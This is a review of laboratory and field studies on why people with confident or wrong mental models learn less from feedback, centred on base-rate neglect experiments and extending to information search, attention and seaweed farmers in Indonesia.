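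## The base-rate experiments: people told the facts learn less from feedback

The earlier sections described theories in which patients, sellers and managers ignore data. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) looked for the same behaviour in real people. They gave two groups of students the same problem and the same kind of feedback, but told only one group the facts needed to solve it. After 200 rounds, the students without the facts were closer to the right answer.

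### A mistake that feels like a solution

Suppose 15% of people have a disease, and a test for it gives the right result 80% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If someone tests positive, how likely is she to be sick? The correct answer is 41%, but many people, including many doctors, answer 80%.

Among 1,000 people, 150 are sick, and 120 of them test positive. The other 850 are healthy, but the test is wrong for 20% of them, so 170 of them test positive too. That makes 290 positive tests, of which 120, or 41%, come from sick people. If p is the share of people who are sick and q is the reliability of the test, then

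P(sick | positive) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) = 0.41

The same reasoning gives 4% after a negative test (30 sick people out of 710).

People who answer 80% ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Someone who neglects the base rate completely answers as if half of all people were sick, which gives 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the same two figures in 1972, in a problem about a witness who identifies the colour of a taxi.

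This mistake is useful for testing the theory because people who make it arrive at a definite answer. Someone who thinks she has worked out that the chance is 80% sees little reason to count how often she is right.

### Two groups and 200 rounds

The experiment used projects instead of patients. In each round, a computer picked one of 100 projects at random, 15 of which were successes and 85 failures, and ran a test on it that was 80% reliable. Each student stated the probability that the project was a success if the test was positive, and the probability that it was a success if the test was negative. She then saw the test result and whether the project was a success. A box on the screen listed all the past results. Her answers did not affect what she saw, so the data were not action-dependent.

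The informed group, 64 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, knew both figures from the start. The uninformed group, another 64, knew only that some projects were successes and that the test had some reliability R. Their instructions said that they didn't have enough information and should guess.

The payment rule rewarded students for stating what they really believed. If a student stated a probability X, the computer drew a number Y, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If Y was at least X, she won $25 with probability Y. If Y was smaller, she won $25 if the project was a success. For a student who thinks the true probability is p, the chance of winning is

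pX + (1 − X²)/2

This is highest when X equals p, and an error lowers it by (X − p)²/2. The best answer was therefore an exact number, which is the kind of goal most favourable to discovery under the theory. But the stakes were low, since a student who completely neglected the base rate lost about 76 cents on average in a round that counted for payment.

In the first round, 56% of the informed group answered 80% and 20%. Only 5% gave the correct answers, although everyone in the group could have calculated them. In the uninformed group, 45% answered 50% to both questions, and most of the rest guessed that a positive test was the better sign.

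The informed group's average belief after a positive test started at 64% and ended at 54%, while the uninformed group's started at 60% and ended at 46%. After a negative test, the final averages were 13% for the informed and 10% for the uninformed. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in these averages. Students' average distance from the truth after a positive test was 21 percentage points in the last round for the informed and about 14 for the uninformed. Taking both kinds of test together, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

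The feedback was more than enough to expose the mistake. Students saw about 59 positive tests on average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a belief of 80% from the true rate of 41% is about 0.36 per positive test, so after 59 tests the results were typically more than a billion times less likely under a rate of 80% than under the true rate.

### The students who didn't learn

The whole gap between the groups came from the informed students who began by completely neglecting the base rate. They ended with an average belief of 61% after a positive test. The rest of the informed group ended at 45%, about the same as the uninformed group. Roughly 13% of the informed group answered 80% and 20% in both the first and last rounds. Those who moved away from these answers ended at 50%, still further from the truth than the uninformed group.

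These students were not a random sample of the informed group, so they may have been slower learners or started further from the correct answer. The *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning* by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel addresses the second possibility by comparing them with the roughly 30% of uninformed students who started with similar beliefs, at least 70% after a positive test and at most 30% after a negative one. By the last round, the neglecters' average belief after a positive test was still about 15 points higher than that of these uninformed students. The uninformed students had guessed their starting beliefs, while the neglecters thought they had calculated theirs, so this is the closest the experiment comes to comparing an unsure agent with a certain one.

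After round 200, Esponda and colleagues asked everyone to recall how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred. The neglecters recalled that 54% of the projects with positive tests had succeeded, when the real figure was 41%. The other informed students remembered 45%, and the uninformed 47%. The neglecters' final beliefs matched their memories about as closely as other students' beliefs matched theirs, but the neglecters' memories were less accurate and erred toward their first answer.

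This supports the idea that inattention mostly means failing to keep a tally. Every result was on the screen, but the neglecters recalled the wrong totals. They may also have reconstructed the totals from what they believed, so the recall task can't show whether the faulty memory caused the belief or the belief caused the faulty memory.

The informed students also worked faster, taking an average of 10.7 minutes over the first 100 rounds, compared with 15 for the uninformed. In the last ten of those rounds, 77% of the informed students left both answers unchanged, compared with 36% of the uninformed.

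### Telling people that they are wrong

Esponda and colleagues tested whether confidence was the obstacle by giving the same facts to 70 students at the University of California, San Diego, and adding a message after the first round. The message told 90% of them that both of their answers were "NOT CORRECT", without giving the right answers or explaining the mistake.

This group's average belief after a positive test ended at 43%. The students who had started with complete neglect ended at 45% and the others at 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. So neglecters could learn from the feedback when they had a reason to. They also kept revising their answers for about 43 rounds longer than the others in their group, according to the published version of Esponda and colleagues' appendix. Neglecters who got no message did not keep revising for longer.

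The comparison has a small weakness because the two groups came from different campuses and participants were not randomly assigned to get the message. But the groups' first answers were similar, and the effect is large.

The message also made the students doubt their answers, and the theory doesn't explain how such doubt starts. They were told they were wrong and then used the data to find a better answer, so they didn't discover their error incidentally. The treatment therefore shows that confidence blocks learning, but not that uncertainty about the best action would have led them to discover the error without help.

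### Letting people stop looking

In two more groups in San Diego, 74 informed and 65 uninformed students could "lock in" their answers at any point. Once a student did so, the computer used those answers for all remaining rounds, and the student saw no more results. Locking in saved some clicking but didn't let anyone leave early.

Only half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of the uninformed. 4% of the informed saw all 200 rounds, compared with 31% of the uninformed. On average, the informed locked in at about round 45 and the uninformed at about round 125. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of how valuable the students thought more information would be, because they decided how much data to see.

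Within the informed group, students who began by completely neglecting the base rate locked in later than the rest, at around round 59 compared with round 34, though this difference may be chance. Esponda and colleagues suggest that the others needed less feedback because they could combine it with the facts. In the theory, too, an agent who is certain of the right answer has as little reason to look at feedback as one who is certain of a wrong answer.

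It is harder to explain why the neglecters kept looking for so long. An agent with a dogmatic belief would have locked in at once, but the twelve students in this group who kept the answers 80% and 20% to the end locked in at round 61 on average. Results from 61 rounds are typically more than 50,000 times less likely under those answers than under the truth. These students apparently watched the results without adding them up.

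### Doing the counting for them

Esponda and colleagues then spared two more groups, of 59 students each, the adding up by showing them a running table of how many times each combination had occurred, with the percentage of successes after each test result. Every 20 rounds the students had to retype the percentages, so they could hardly avoid reading them.

With this help, the informed group ended at 44% after a positive test and the uninformed group at 41%. The difference was no longer statistically significant. However, 8% of the informed students still gave the neglecters' answers in both the first and last rounds.

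The table compares the average beliefs after a positive test in round 200. The correct answer is 41%.

| Group | Students | Average belief | Those who began with complete neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | 64 | 54% | 61% |
| Uninformed | 64 | 46% | none |
| Informed, then told they were wrong | 70 | 43% | 45% |
| Informed, could stop looking | 74 | 55% | 64% |
| Uninformed, could stop looking | 65 | 48% | none |
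| Informed, with running percentages | 59 | 44% | 46% |
| Uninformed, with running percentages | 59 | 41% | none |

Something similar happened in the original informed group when each student saw a table of her own results after the 200 rounds and the recall task. The average belief after a positive test fell by about 14 points, even though the students had already seen everything in their tables.

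Seeing running percentages helped both the informed and the uninformed students. In the uninformed group, the average distance from the correct answer after a positive test fell from about 14 points to 7. If paying attention had taken these students almost no effort, as Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume, the percentages would have helped only the informed group. The uninformed students had no answer of their own to defend and plenty of reason to count, but they still lost information because counting takes work.

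So the ordinary effort of attending to the data explains part of the failure to learn. In the informed group, its effect is difficult to separate from that of misjudging how useful the data are, because even a little work will put off someone who expects to gain nothing from it. Under the theory, an agent who is certain of the 80% figure can also ignore a percentage on the screen, but having to type it in removed that option.

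### Confidence and attention as two numbers

Esponda and colleagues used a simple learning model to estimate how much of the gap came from confidence and how much from attention. A student begins with an estimate p0 of the success rate after, say, a positive test. Her uncertainty about that rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown percentage, with variance p0(1 − p0)/(η + 1). The higher η is, the more confident she is. After n positive tests, of which a share f were successes, her belief is

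(η × p0 + σn × f) / (η + σn)

A student's confidence therefore works like η imaginary observations that all agree with her first estimate. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures attention. A student with a σ of 0.1 learns as much from ten results as a fully attentive student does from one.

A student whose belief hardly moves could be very confident or very inattentive, and her answers alone can't show which. Esponda and colleagues therefore assumed that σ was 1 in the groups with running percentages and estimated η from those groups. They then used these values of η to estimate σ in the original groups.

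| | Informed | Uninformed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence (η), positive test | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Confidence (η), negative test | 5.9 | 25 as printed, probably 2.5 |
| Attention (σ), positive test | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Attention (σ), negative test | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The printed figure of 25 is almost certainly an error, probably a misprint of 2.5. It contradicts the paper's statement that confidence was higher in the informed group, and it doesn't fit the data. After 50 rounds, the uninformed students with running percentages had seen about 36 negative tests, and on average they put the chance of success after a negative test at 7%. If they started at about 39%, like the original uninformed group, an η of 25 would have left them at about 19%, while an η of 2.5 would have left them between 6% and 7%. Readers can check this against Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel's *Data and Code* (2024).

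For 59 positive tests, the formula gives a final belief of about 51% for the informed group and 44% for the uninformed, a little below the actual averages. If the informed students had kept their confidence but been as attentive as the uninformed, the formula would give about 48%. In the model, lower attention therefore explains roughly half of the gap between the groups, and confidence explains most of the rest.

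These estimates describe averages and fit some individuals badly. An η of 4.2 represents little confidence, because five positive tests would outweigh it if the student gave them her full attention. A student with that η would not still answer 80% after 200 rounds, but some students did. The model also assumes that students remember the success rate correctly, but in the recall task the neglecters remembered it as higher than it was.

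The model also differs more deeply from the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues. A Beta distribution gives some probability to every range of success rates, so the agent in this model never rules out the truth and will eventually reach it if σ is above zero. Her low attention is a number fitted to the data, whereas in the theory it follows from her beliefs. The estimates measure how much less the informed students learned from the results, but they don't test the theory's explanation. An experiment of 200 rounds also can't show that an error would last forever. When Esponda and colleagues extended the model's predictions to 1,000 rounds, average beliefs kept moving towards the truth, with the informed group still behind.

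### What the uninformed group didn't learn

By the end of the experiment, both original groups had seen their results in tables, and nearly everyone's answers to the old problem were close to correct. They then faced a new problem, in which 95 of the 100 projects were successes and the test was 85% reliable. This time both groups knew the figures, and they got no feedback. The correct answers are 99% after a positive test and 77% after a negative one, while ignoring the base rate completely gives 85% and 15%.

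This time the informed group did better. Only 25% of its members gave answers within five points of the one that ignores the base rate completely, compared with 47% of the uninformed group. But the informed group's average answer after a negative test was 41%, far below the correct 77%, so what they had learned transferred only partly.

The uninformed students had learned the right numbers for the first problem without learning how to calculate them. They had never used a base rate, so feedback could not show them that they would use one wrongly. Almost half of them did so as soon as they received the facts. The informed students had calculated an answer and later seen that it was wrong, and some of them understood why.

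This limits how far the main result supports the theory. In Proposition 3, which shows that extra knowledge can keep an error hidden, both agents start with the same error. Here the facts caused the error, and the uninformed group had no base-rate error to discover while it was learning. Its better performance shows that people learn more from data when they don't already have an answer. Incidental learning requires this, but the group did not discover that any of its beliefs were wrong.

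A closer experiment would give everyone the base rate but tell some people only that the test's reliability was either 70% or 80%. A student who neglected the base rate would expect either 70% or 80% of the projects with positive tests to be successes, and she would need to count them to find out which. If the reliability was really 80%, she would find about 41%, and so might discover her mistake while trying to learn the reliability. Uncertainty about the base rate wouldn't have this effect, because she doesn't use the base rate. Esponda and colleagues didn't run a treatment of this kind.

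### A vote that looks like a gamble

To see whether the result held for a different mistake, Esponda and colleagues ran an online voting task with 130 people in each of four groups. Each participant and a computer vote for option 1 or option 2. Option 2 wins only if both vote for it; otherwise option 1 wins. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays $10 if a random number from 1 to 100 is above 60, and nothing otherwise. The computer votes for option 2 exactly when the number is above 60.

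Option 2 is the better vote for everybody, because it pays either $6 or $10. If the number is 60 or below, the computer votes for option 1, and the participant gets $6 whatever she does. Her vote matters only when the number is above 60, and option 2 then pays $10. People who miss this think they are choosing between a safe $6 and a 40% chance of $10 according to their taste for risk, so they see no mistake to correct.

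Participants voted once and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task for 99 rounds, in which they alternately saw what a voter for option 1 and a voter for option 2 had earned. The uninformed group saw letters instead of the amounts and didn't know how the computer voted.

| | Average confidence | Correct vote in the last round | Same, among those wrong at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
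| Informed, plain description | 3.76 | 57% | 43% |
| Uninformed, plain description | 2.55 | 75% | 70% |
| Informed, complicated description | 3.39 | 70% | 57% |
| Uninformed, complicated description | 2.76 | 73% | 69% |

With the plain description, the informed group again learned less. More than half of its members who voted wrongly at first still did so in the last round, although they had seen about 50 payments to people who voted for option 2, none of them zero. Like the man with the useless oil, they didn't notice that the outcome they expected never happened.

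The other two groups faced the same problem, but the options were deliberately described in a complicated way that hid their resemblance to a gamble. Informed participants were less confident with this description, and they learned more. Their final score was only 3 points below the uninformed participants' score, a difference easily explained by chance. Among people who were wrong at first, the gap was still 12 points, which may also be due to chance but is harder to dismiss.

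This is better evidence for the role of confidence than the main comparison, since both informed groups had all the facts and nobody told them they were wrong. But average confidence fell by only about 0.4 on a five-point scale, and the complicated description may have changed more than confidence. Some people who read it may never have seen the choice as one between a safe and a risky option. The results imply that about 42% of informed participants voted correctly at first with the complicated description, compared with 34% with the plain one. That head start explains only two or three of the 13 points by which the first group's final score was higher, so most of the improvement came from learning.

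### A replication with three states

In *Pre-Analysis Plan* (May 2026), Dong, Huang and Yu planned to repeat the main comparison and extend it to a more complicated problem, using four groups of 60 students. Two groups would repeat the original experiment, one with the facts and one without. The other two would face projects that can also be neutral, again with and without the facts.

In the new version, 10 projects are successes, 25 are neutral and 65 are failures, and they test positive with probabilities of 80%, 45% and 15% respectively. The correct chance of success after a positive test is about 28%. Dong and colleagues expect some students to ignore how common each kind of project is and scale the three probabilities down to total 100%, which would put the chance of success at 57%.

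They add a third state because Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, found that people react too little to information when there are two equally likely states and too much when there are three. Dong and colleagues predict that the facts will hinder learning in both versions and that the size of the effect will differ between them, but they don't predict which version will show the larger effect. The voting task suggests the effect could be smaller with three states, if the harder problem makes people less sure of their first answer. But the plan doesn't include a measure of confidence, so the experiment couldn't confirm that explanation.

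The plan includes the recall task, the summary tables and a final problem with new figures, but no warning message and no option to stop looking. It is therefore a better test of whether the gap is real than of what causes it. Dong and colleagues calculate that each comparison of 120 students has about a 74% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assume, so a failure to find the gap would be only moderate evidence against it.

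They scheduled the sessions for 28 May to 28 June 2026. Their registry entry, *Mental Models and Learning in Complex Environments* (2026), last registered on 3 June, describes the study as in development and lists no data or papers.

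## Other laboratory studies of certainty, search and attention

Most students in the base-rate experiments saw every result whether they wanted to or not. To test whether certainty stops people from looking, an experimenter has to make looking optional and preferably charge for it. Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, using a task on which nobody could have had an opinion beforehand.

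### Paying for a second look

In one study, 370 American adults, and later another 364, saw two boxes of flickering dots. Each person said which box held more dots and how sure they were. Before giving a final answer, they could give up either 5 or 20 points to see a clearer version. A correct final answer earned 100 points. The difficulty was adjusted for each person so that everyone's first answer was right about 71% of the time.

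The value of the second look depends on her confidence. If she thinks she is right with probability c, even perfect evidence can gain her at most 100 × (1 − c) points on average. At a price of 20 points, she should never buy it if she is more than 80% sure. People broadly behaved this way, buying the second look less often when they were confident and when it cost more.

Schulz and colleagues also gave all participants questionnaires about their politics and how rigidly they held their beliefs, and used the answers to calculate a dogmatism score. More dogmatic people bought fewer second looks. The relationship was weak, with a standardised coefficient of −0.12 across both samples, and accounted for about 1% of the variation in dogmatism. More dogmatic people also gave slightly fewer correct final answers and earned less, despite buying fewer second looks.

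This kind of dogmatism differs from a dogmatic belief in the theory. On the dots task, dogmatic people were no more confident than anyone else. They bought the second look about as often as other people when they felt sure, but less often when they felt unsure, because their doubts had less influence on whether they looked. By contrast, the patient who is certain about untreated colds has no doubts, but would look if she had any. Making her less certain would help, but it might do little for someone who already has doubts and doesn't act on them.

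*Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* also reports that more dogmatic people sampled less information, in a different experiment.

Confident people were usually right about the dots, so it made sense for them to save their points. The theory, however, is about people who are confident and wrong. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes a French experiment that is closer to that case. Participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. They could then pay a small fee to learn the answer, and they were still more willing to pay when they were less confident. Those who were confidently wrong were therefore less likely to see the correction.

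Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed a large public data set on how people search before choosing. They found that people searched partly to learn how the problem was set up, as well as how much each option paid on average. Such a search could expose a wrong model, but it responds to doubts people already have, so it isn't evidence that they look for mistakes they have never thought of.

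### Confident people who are told they are wrong

In general-knowledge quizzes, people are more likely to correct an error if they made it confidently. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found it in 2001 when they asked people questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, told them the right answers, and tested them again. If confident people don't look for corrections, one might have expected their errors to be the hardest to correct.

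Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2011 that the effect was still there a week later. But when people failed to correct an error on the later test, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer if they had originally been confident in it.

Hypercorrection is compatible with the finding that confident people search less. Suppose a quiz awards 100 points for a right answer, and a player can give up some points to see the answer first. Seeing it is worth 40 points to her if she is 60% sure of her own answer, but only 1 point if she is 99% sure. If somebody shows her the answer for free and she is wrong, she learns something she thought had a 40% chance of being true in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. The more confident she is, the less reason she has to look, but the more surprised she will be to see that she is wrong, and surprise is the usual explanation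 for hypercorrection.

These experiments tested the two halves of this explanation separately. A direct test would offer people a chance to buy the answer, then show it to everyone and measure whether those least willing to buy it learned the most from it.

Hypercorrection also suggests that people who call themselves completely sure rarely hold a dogmatic belief in the strict sense, since under Bayes' rule they could never give it up. Alternatively, they may hold one and replace their model when told that they are wrong. Either way, the quiz explicitly corrects them, like the "NOT CORRECT" message in the base-rate experiments, while the bagel seller gets no such correction from her sales.

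*Updating false beliefs* (Olcaysoy Okten, Huang and Oettingen, 2022) seems at first to contradict hypercorrection. In the study, 235 people judged whether each of 60 statements was true, saw the right answer, and later judged all the statements again. Forty of the statements were common misconceptions, such as that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. On average, participants corrected 65% of the misconceptions they had believed.

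Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues also measured "misplaced certainty" by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I know things that are unknowable". People who agreed more strongly corrected fewer of their errors (correlation of −0.39). People who said they knew things that can be known corrected slightly more errors (correlation of 0.18).

This measures a general habit of mind, whereas hypercorrection concerns confidence in a particular answer, so both findings can be true. A person may correct her most confident errors more often than her other errors and still correct fewer errors overall than someone else.

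It is less clear why misplaced certainty goes with poor learning. Before the feedback, people with more misplaced certainty believed only slightly more misconceptions than others did (a correlation of 0.12). After the feedback, the correlation was 0.43. They were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. That is hard to explain if they were defending their opinions, since someone who ignores all criticism should keep her correct answers. They may have taken in less of the feedback. Careless answering could also produce this pattern. Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues excluded 15 people who failed attention checks, but other careless participants may have remained.

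### Where unsure people look

Incidental learning also requires unsure people to notice data that people who are sure would ignore. An eye-tracking experiment with 44 students at the University of New South Wales gives some evidence that unsure people look more widely.

In each of 256 rounds, a student saw two cards and bet "up" or "down". One card indicated which bet was better, and the other was irrelevant. The better bet earned 15 points on average and the worse one 10. Half of the students always received these amounts. For the other half, each amount could be up to 6 points higher or lower.

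The students with variable payoffs spent more of each round looking at the cards, and the difference in payoffs accounted for about 24% of the variation in looking time between students. These students also divided their gaze more evenly between the useful card and the irrelevant one, although both groups looked more at the useful card.

The result fits the theory only loosely. With variable payoffs, after ten results from each bet, the better one would typically be ahead by about three standard errors, so the students should soon have been nearly certain which bet was best. But the gap in looking time grew as the experiment went on. The students seem to have been responding to the unpredictability of the payoffs, which an agent in the theory would ignore once it knew what to do. They also had no hidden error to find, since the second card really was irrelevant.

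In other experiments, people who are very unsure avoid what they know least about. In *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy had 194 people explore a simulated room with four tables. Each table held two decks of cards in two colours, and people had to learn which deck had more cards of each colour. On each trial, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing for exploring but received $0.25 for each table they got right in a later test.

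People usually chose the table they were less sure about. But on about 22% of trials, when they knew very little about either table, they preferred the one they knew better. Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when both answers seem equally likely. People preferred the better-known table when the two tables' entropies added up to more than 1.28, out of a possible 1.39. Someone equally unsure about both tables would exceed 1.28 if they were less than about two-thirds sure of the answer at each.

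People who did this more strongly performed no worse in the test, and even slightly better, even though there is usually more to learn from the less familiar table. Abir and colleagues suggest that this behavior saves mental effort. People tended to be most unsure early in a round, when they had seen few cards, so the effect of uncertainty is hard to separate from the effect of time, but the pattern remained when Abir and colleagues adjusted for the number of trials.

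People also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, studied 56 people who repeatedly chose between two options whose payoffs sometimes changed without warning. Some people favoured the option they were less sure about and others avoided it, and these preferences were stable from one day to the next. Strong but opposite effects of uncertainty on different people can therefore cancel out in a group average. Greater uncertainty also made people rely more on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice.

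In the theory, more doubt never makes an agent avoid useful data. But a person who is unsure about everything may keep studying what she knows best. If her error lies elsewhere, she will take longer to find it.

### Missing what is in plain view

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' theory also implies that an agent can fail to notice an event that would refute its model outright. This is more plausible given how much people miss when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

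Experts also fail to notice things they aren't looking for. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, one of which contained an inserted picture of a gorilla. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. An eye tracker showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Gaze is therefore an imperfect measure of what people notice, which is another reason to be cautious about the card experiment.

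However, counting passes and searching scans are demanding tasks, so these people may have missed the gorilla because they had no attention to spare. The agent in the theory has plenty of attention but sees no use for the data. The viewers also lost nothing by missing the gorilla, since it didn't affect the number of passes. These experiments make it plausible that people overlook conspicuous events, but they don't test whether a false model causes people to do so.

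Children are sometimes better than adults at noticing what they weren't told to watch. In 2017, Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky showed overlapping red and green shapes to 34 children aged four or five and 35 adults, and told them to attend to one colour. Adults noticed more of the changes to shapes of that colour (94%, against 86% for children), but children noticed more of the changes to shapes of the other colour (77%, against 63% for adults).

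Because adults focused better than the children, they missed more of everything else. But the children had the same instructions and were in no more doubt about the task. They were probably worse at ignoring things, so the experiment doesn't show that doubt widens attention.

A more direct way to test the theory is to change what people expect to need. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) made such a comparison in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*. They showed 230 students 11 data sets, each with 27 observations of an imaginary machine that had a red light and a blue light and sometimes made a sound. The students could take notes. Later, without the data, they had to predict the sound from the lights. They got 71% of the predictions right, while the best possible rule would have got 81%.

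Most of the students knew from the start that they would have to predict the sound from both lights. Another 70 knew only that they would have to predict the sound or one of the lights, perhaps with some of the information missing. According to the theory, the students with the less specific task had reason to notice more relationships in the data. But the two groups predicted the sound equally well.

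This is only weak evidence against the theory. Both groups needed to know how each light was related to the sound, so they had the same reason to notice the relationships that the comparison tested. The less specific task gave students an extra reason to notice how the two lights were related to each other, but Fréchette and colleagues didn't compare the groups on that.

Their other results limit what the theory explains. In data sets where both mistakes were possible, students ignored a relevant light 24% of the time and used an irrelevant one 20% of the time. Nobody had given them a false model, and because the machine was abstract, they had little reason to start with one. So people can overlook an important variable without first being certain that it doesn't matter.

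Ignoring a relevant light also lowered accuracy more than using the irrelevant one. In one of the simpler data sets, the drops were about 30 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The two mistakes were about equally common, although the theory suggests that people should discover a needless distinction more easily than a missing one. But the students got no feedback on their predictions, so they had little chance to discover either.

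Of the people who ignored a relevant light when the pattern was clear, 67% did so again in a noisier version of the same problem. Only about half of the students summarised the data in their notes in a way that would help them predict. Some had recorded all the information but hadn't added it up, like the base-rate students who forgot how often projects had succeeded.

### When choices determine the feedback

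The experiments described so far mostly concerned data that people could see or buy whatever they did. In 2018, Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied what happens when inattention also keeps people from getting data. Their participants chose which items to approach and which to avoid. Suppose an item is harmful only if it has two particular features together. Someone who attends to just one of these features will avoid everything that has it, including the harmless items. She then never sees the results that would show her the second feature matters. Rich and Gureckis called this a learning trap, and found that people fell into it even when the experimenters changed the task in ways that should have helped.

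In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) looked for traps in people's beliefs about their own ability. She gave 86 students at New York University short quizzes on six topics and asked them to guess whether each score was low, medium or high. For each topic, they then made 11 choices among three gambles and saw ten results after each choice. The chance of success depended on the gamble, a hidden rate and a quiz score. The quiz score was the student's own in one group and another participant's in the other.

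Suppose a student has a medium score but thinks it is high, and the hidden rate is medium. If she picks the gamble that is best at a low rate, it succeeds 45% of the time, exactly as often as it would for a high scorer at a low rate. So she concludes that the rate is low and that she has found the best gamble, although another one would succeed 65% of the time. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, like the overconfident worker's.

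In this example, she could escape her mistaken belief without losing much. She thinks the better gamble would succeed only 35% of the time, so she would expect to lose one success out of ten by trying it for one round. The ten results would typically be about six times more likely under the true success rate than under the one she believes.

Few students were trapped. Galindo counted a student as having learned the hidden rate if at least three of her last four choices matched it. This happened in 38% of cases, and slightly more often (43%) when a trap existed. She classified about 17% as trapped, using a similar standard of three choices out of four. Random choices would meet that standard for any given gamble about 11% of the time, so some of these students may not have been trapped.

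This doesn't refute the theory, because most of its strongest predictions concern people who are certain. Galindo counted a guess as misspecified whenever it was wrong, even if the student had called it a random guess. A student with real doubts about her score has a reason to try other gambles, so her escape would be consistent with the theory.

Galindo concludes that biased updating explains the students' behaviour better than traps do. The students reacted strongly to bad results, switching to gambles suited to a lower rate, but they didn't switch to gambles suited to a higher rate after good results. About a third began with a correct guess about the score and ended up overestimating it. The tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because students who were learning about someone else's score made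 similar choices.

Galindo also describes an experiment by Lorenz Götte and Marta Kozakiewicz (2022), in which people with a false belief about their ability moved in the direction the theory predicts but did not reach the trap.

Heidhues and colleagues' theory of self-defeating learning predicts that overconfident people do worse when their own choices generate the feedback. Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, tested this prediction with 128 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

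The students first took a short intelligence test and estimated the probability of each of five possible rankings for themselves. A third of them (42 students) assigned zero probability to their true ranking and to every lower one, so they were dogmatic in the strict sense, at least according to their answers.

Each student then managed an imaginary project of unknown quality, between 0 and 100, for 1,000 periods. She chose how much to invest, with later choices covering 10 or 100 periods at once. The best investment equaled the project's quality, and profits also depended on the student's ranking. After each choice, she learned whether profits had met the company's expectations. This feedback was based on the student's own investments in one group and always on an investment of 100 in the other, although her own choices still determined her pay in the second group.

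Suppose a student's ability is 40 but she is certain that it is 60, and her project's quality is 50. If the feedback comes from an investment of 100, she will eventually estimate the quality as

50 × (40 + 100) / (60 + 100) = 43.75

If the feedback comes from her own investments, her estimate will settle at 40, because 50 × (40 + 40) / (60 + 40) = 40. She underestimates the project in both cases, but by more when she generates the feedback herself.

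The first part of the prediction held. By the end, the overconfident students were investing about 10 points too little, while the others were close to the best amount on average. If the overconfident students had followed Bayes' rule and never questioned their ability, they would have invested about 6 points less than they did. A computer had calculated the project's expected quality for each possible ranking, so the students only needed to decide what they believed about their own ranking. The experiment shows that many people hold on to an overconfident belief about their ability, but not that they would draw the same conclusions about a project without this help.

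The second part of the prediction didn't hold. Overconfident students did no worse when their own choices generated the feedback. At the end, their investments were 1.6 points closer to the best amount than those of overconfident students in the other group, with a standard error of 4.7. But with only about 20 overconfident students in each group, a difference of 4 points in the predicted direction, as in the example above, would be well within the margin of error.

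Özyılmaz suggests that students who generated their own feedback learned more about their ability, which offset the harm, but the difference in learning between the groups was not statistically significant. Overall, 22% of the overconfident students (about nine people) moved from a model that ruled out their true ranking to one that gave it some probability. Among the 86 other students, 13% (about eleven people) moved the other way.

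Some of these changes may be noise in how people reported their beliefs. The feedback contained little information about ability. In the example, 1,000 results at an investment of 50 would typically favour the truth over the student's final belief by a factor of only about 1.05. She also had little to gain from learning the truth, since investing 40 instead of 50 lowered her chance of winning the $25 prize by only a quarter of a percentage point.

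## Evidence from farms, firms and commuters

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) examined what seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia had learned from growing their crop. The farmers had grown it for 18 years on average and harvested it about every five weeks, whereas students in a laboratory have an hour or two to find a mistake.

### Eighteen years of seaweed

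A farmer cuts raw seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, ties the pods to lines and stretches the lines between stakes in shallow water. Nearly all of the 489 farmers in the survey could say how far apart their lines were and what the best distance between pods was. But 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size.

Pod size had a large effect on farmers' estimated earnings. Hanna and colleagues ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers chosen at random. In 65 of the plots, the farmer cut pods as usual and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. From the yields, they estimated that a typical farmer would earn 7% more by planting only the best of the three sizes than by planting his average size, and 23% more than by planting only the worst. In the other 52 plots they tried a wider range of weights, and the estimated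 gain over the farmer's average was 38%. These figures are predictions that assume constant prices, since nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The trial on the 52 plots also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres between pods. The shorter spacing was better for 80% of farmers, and most already used it.

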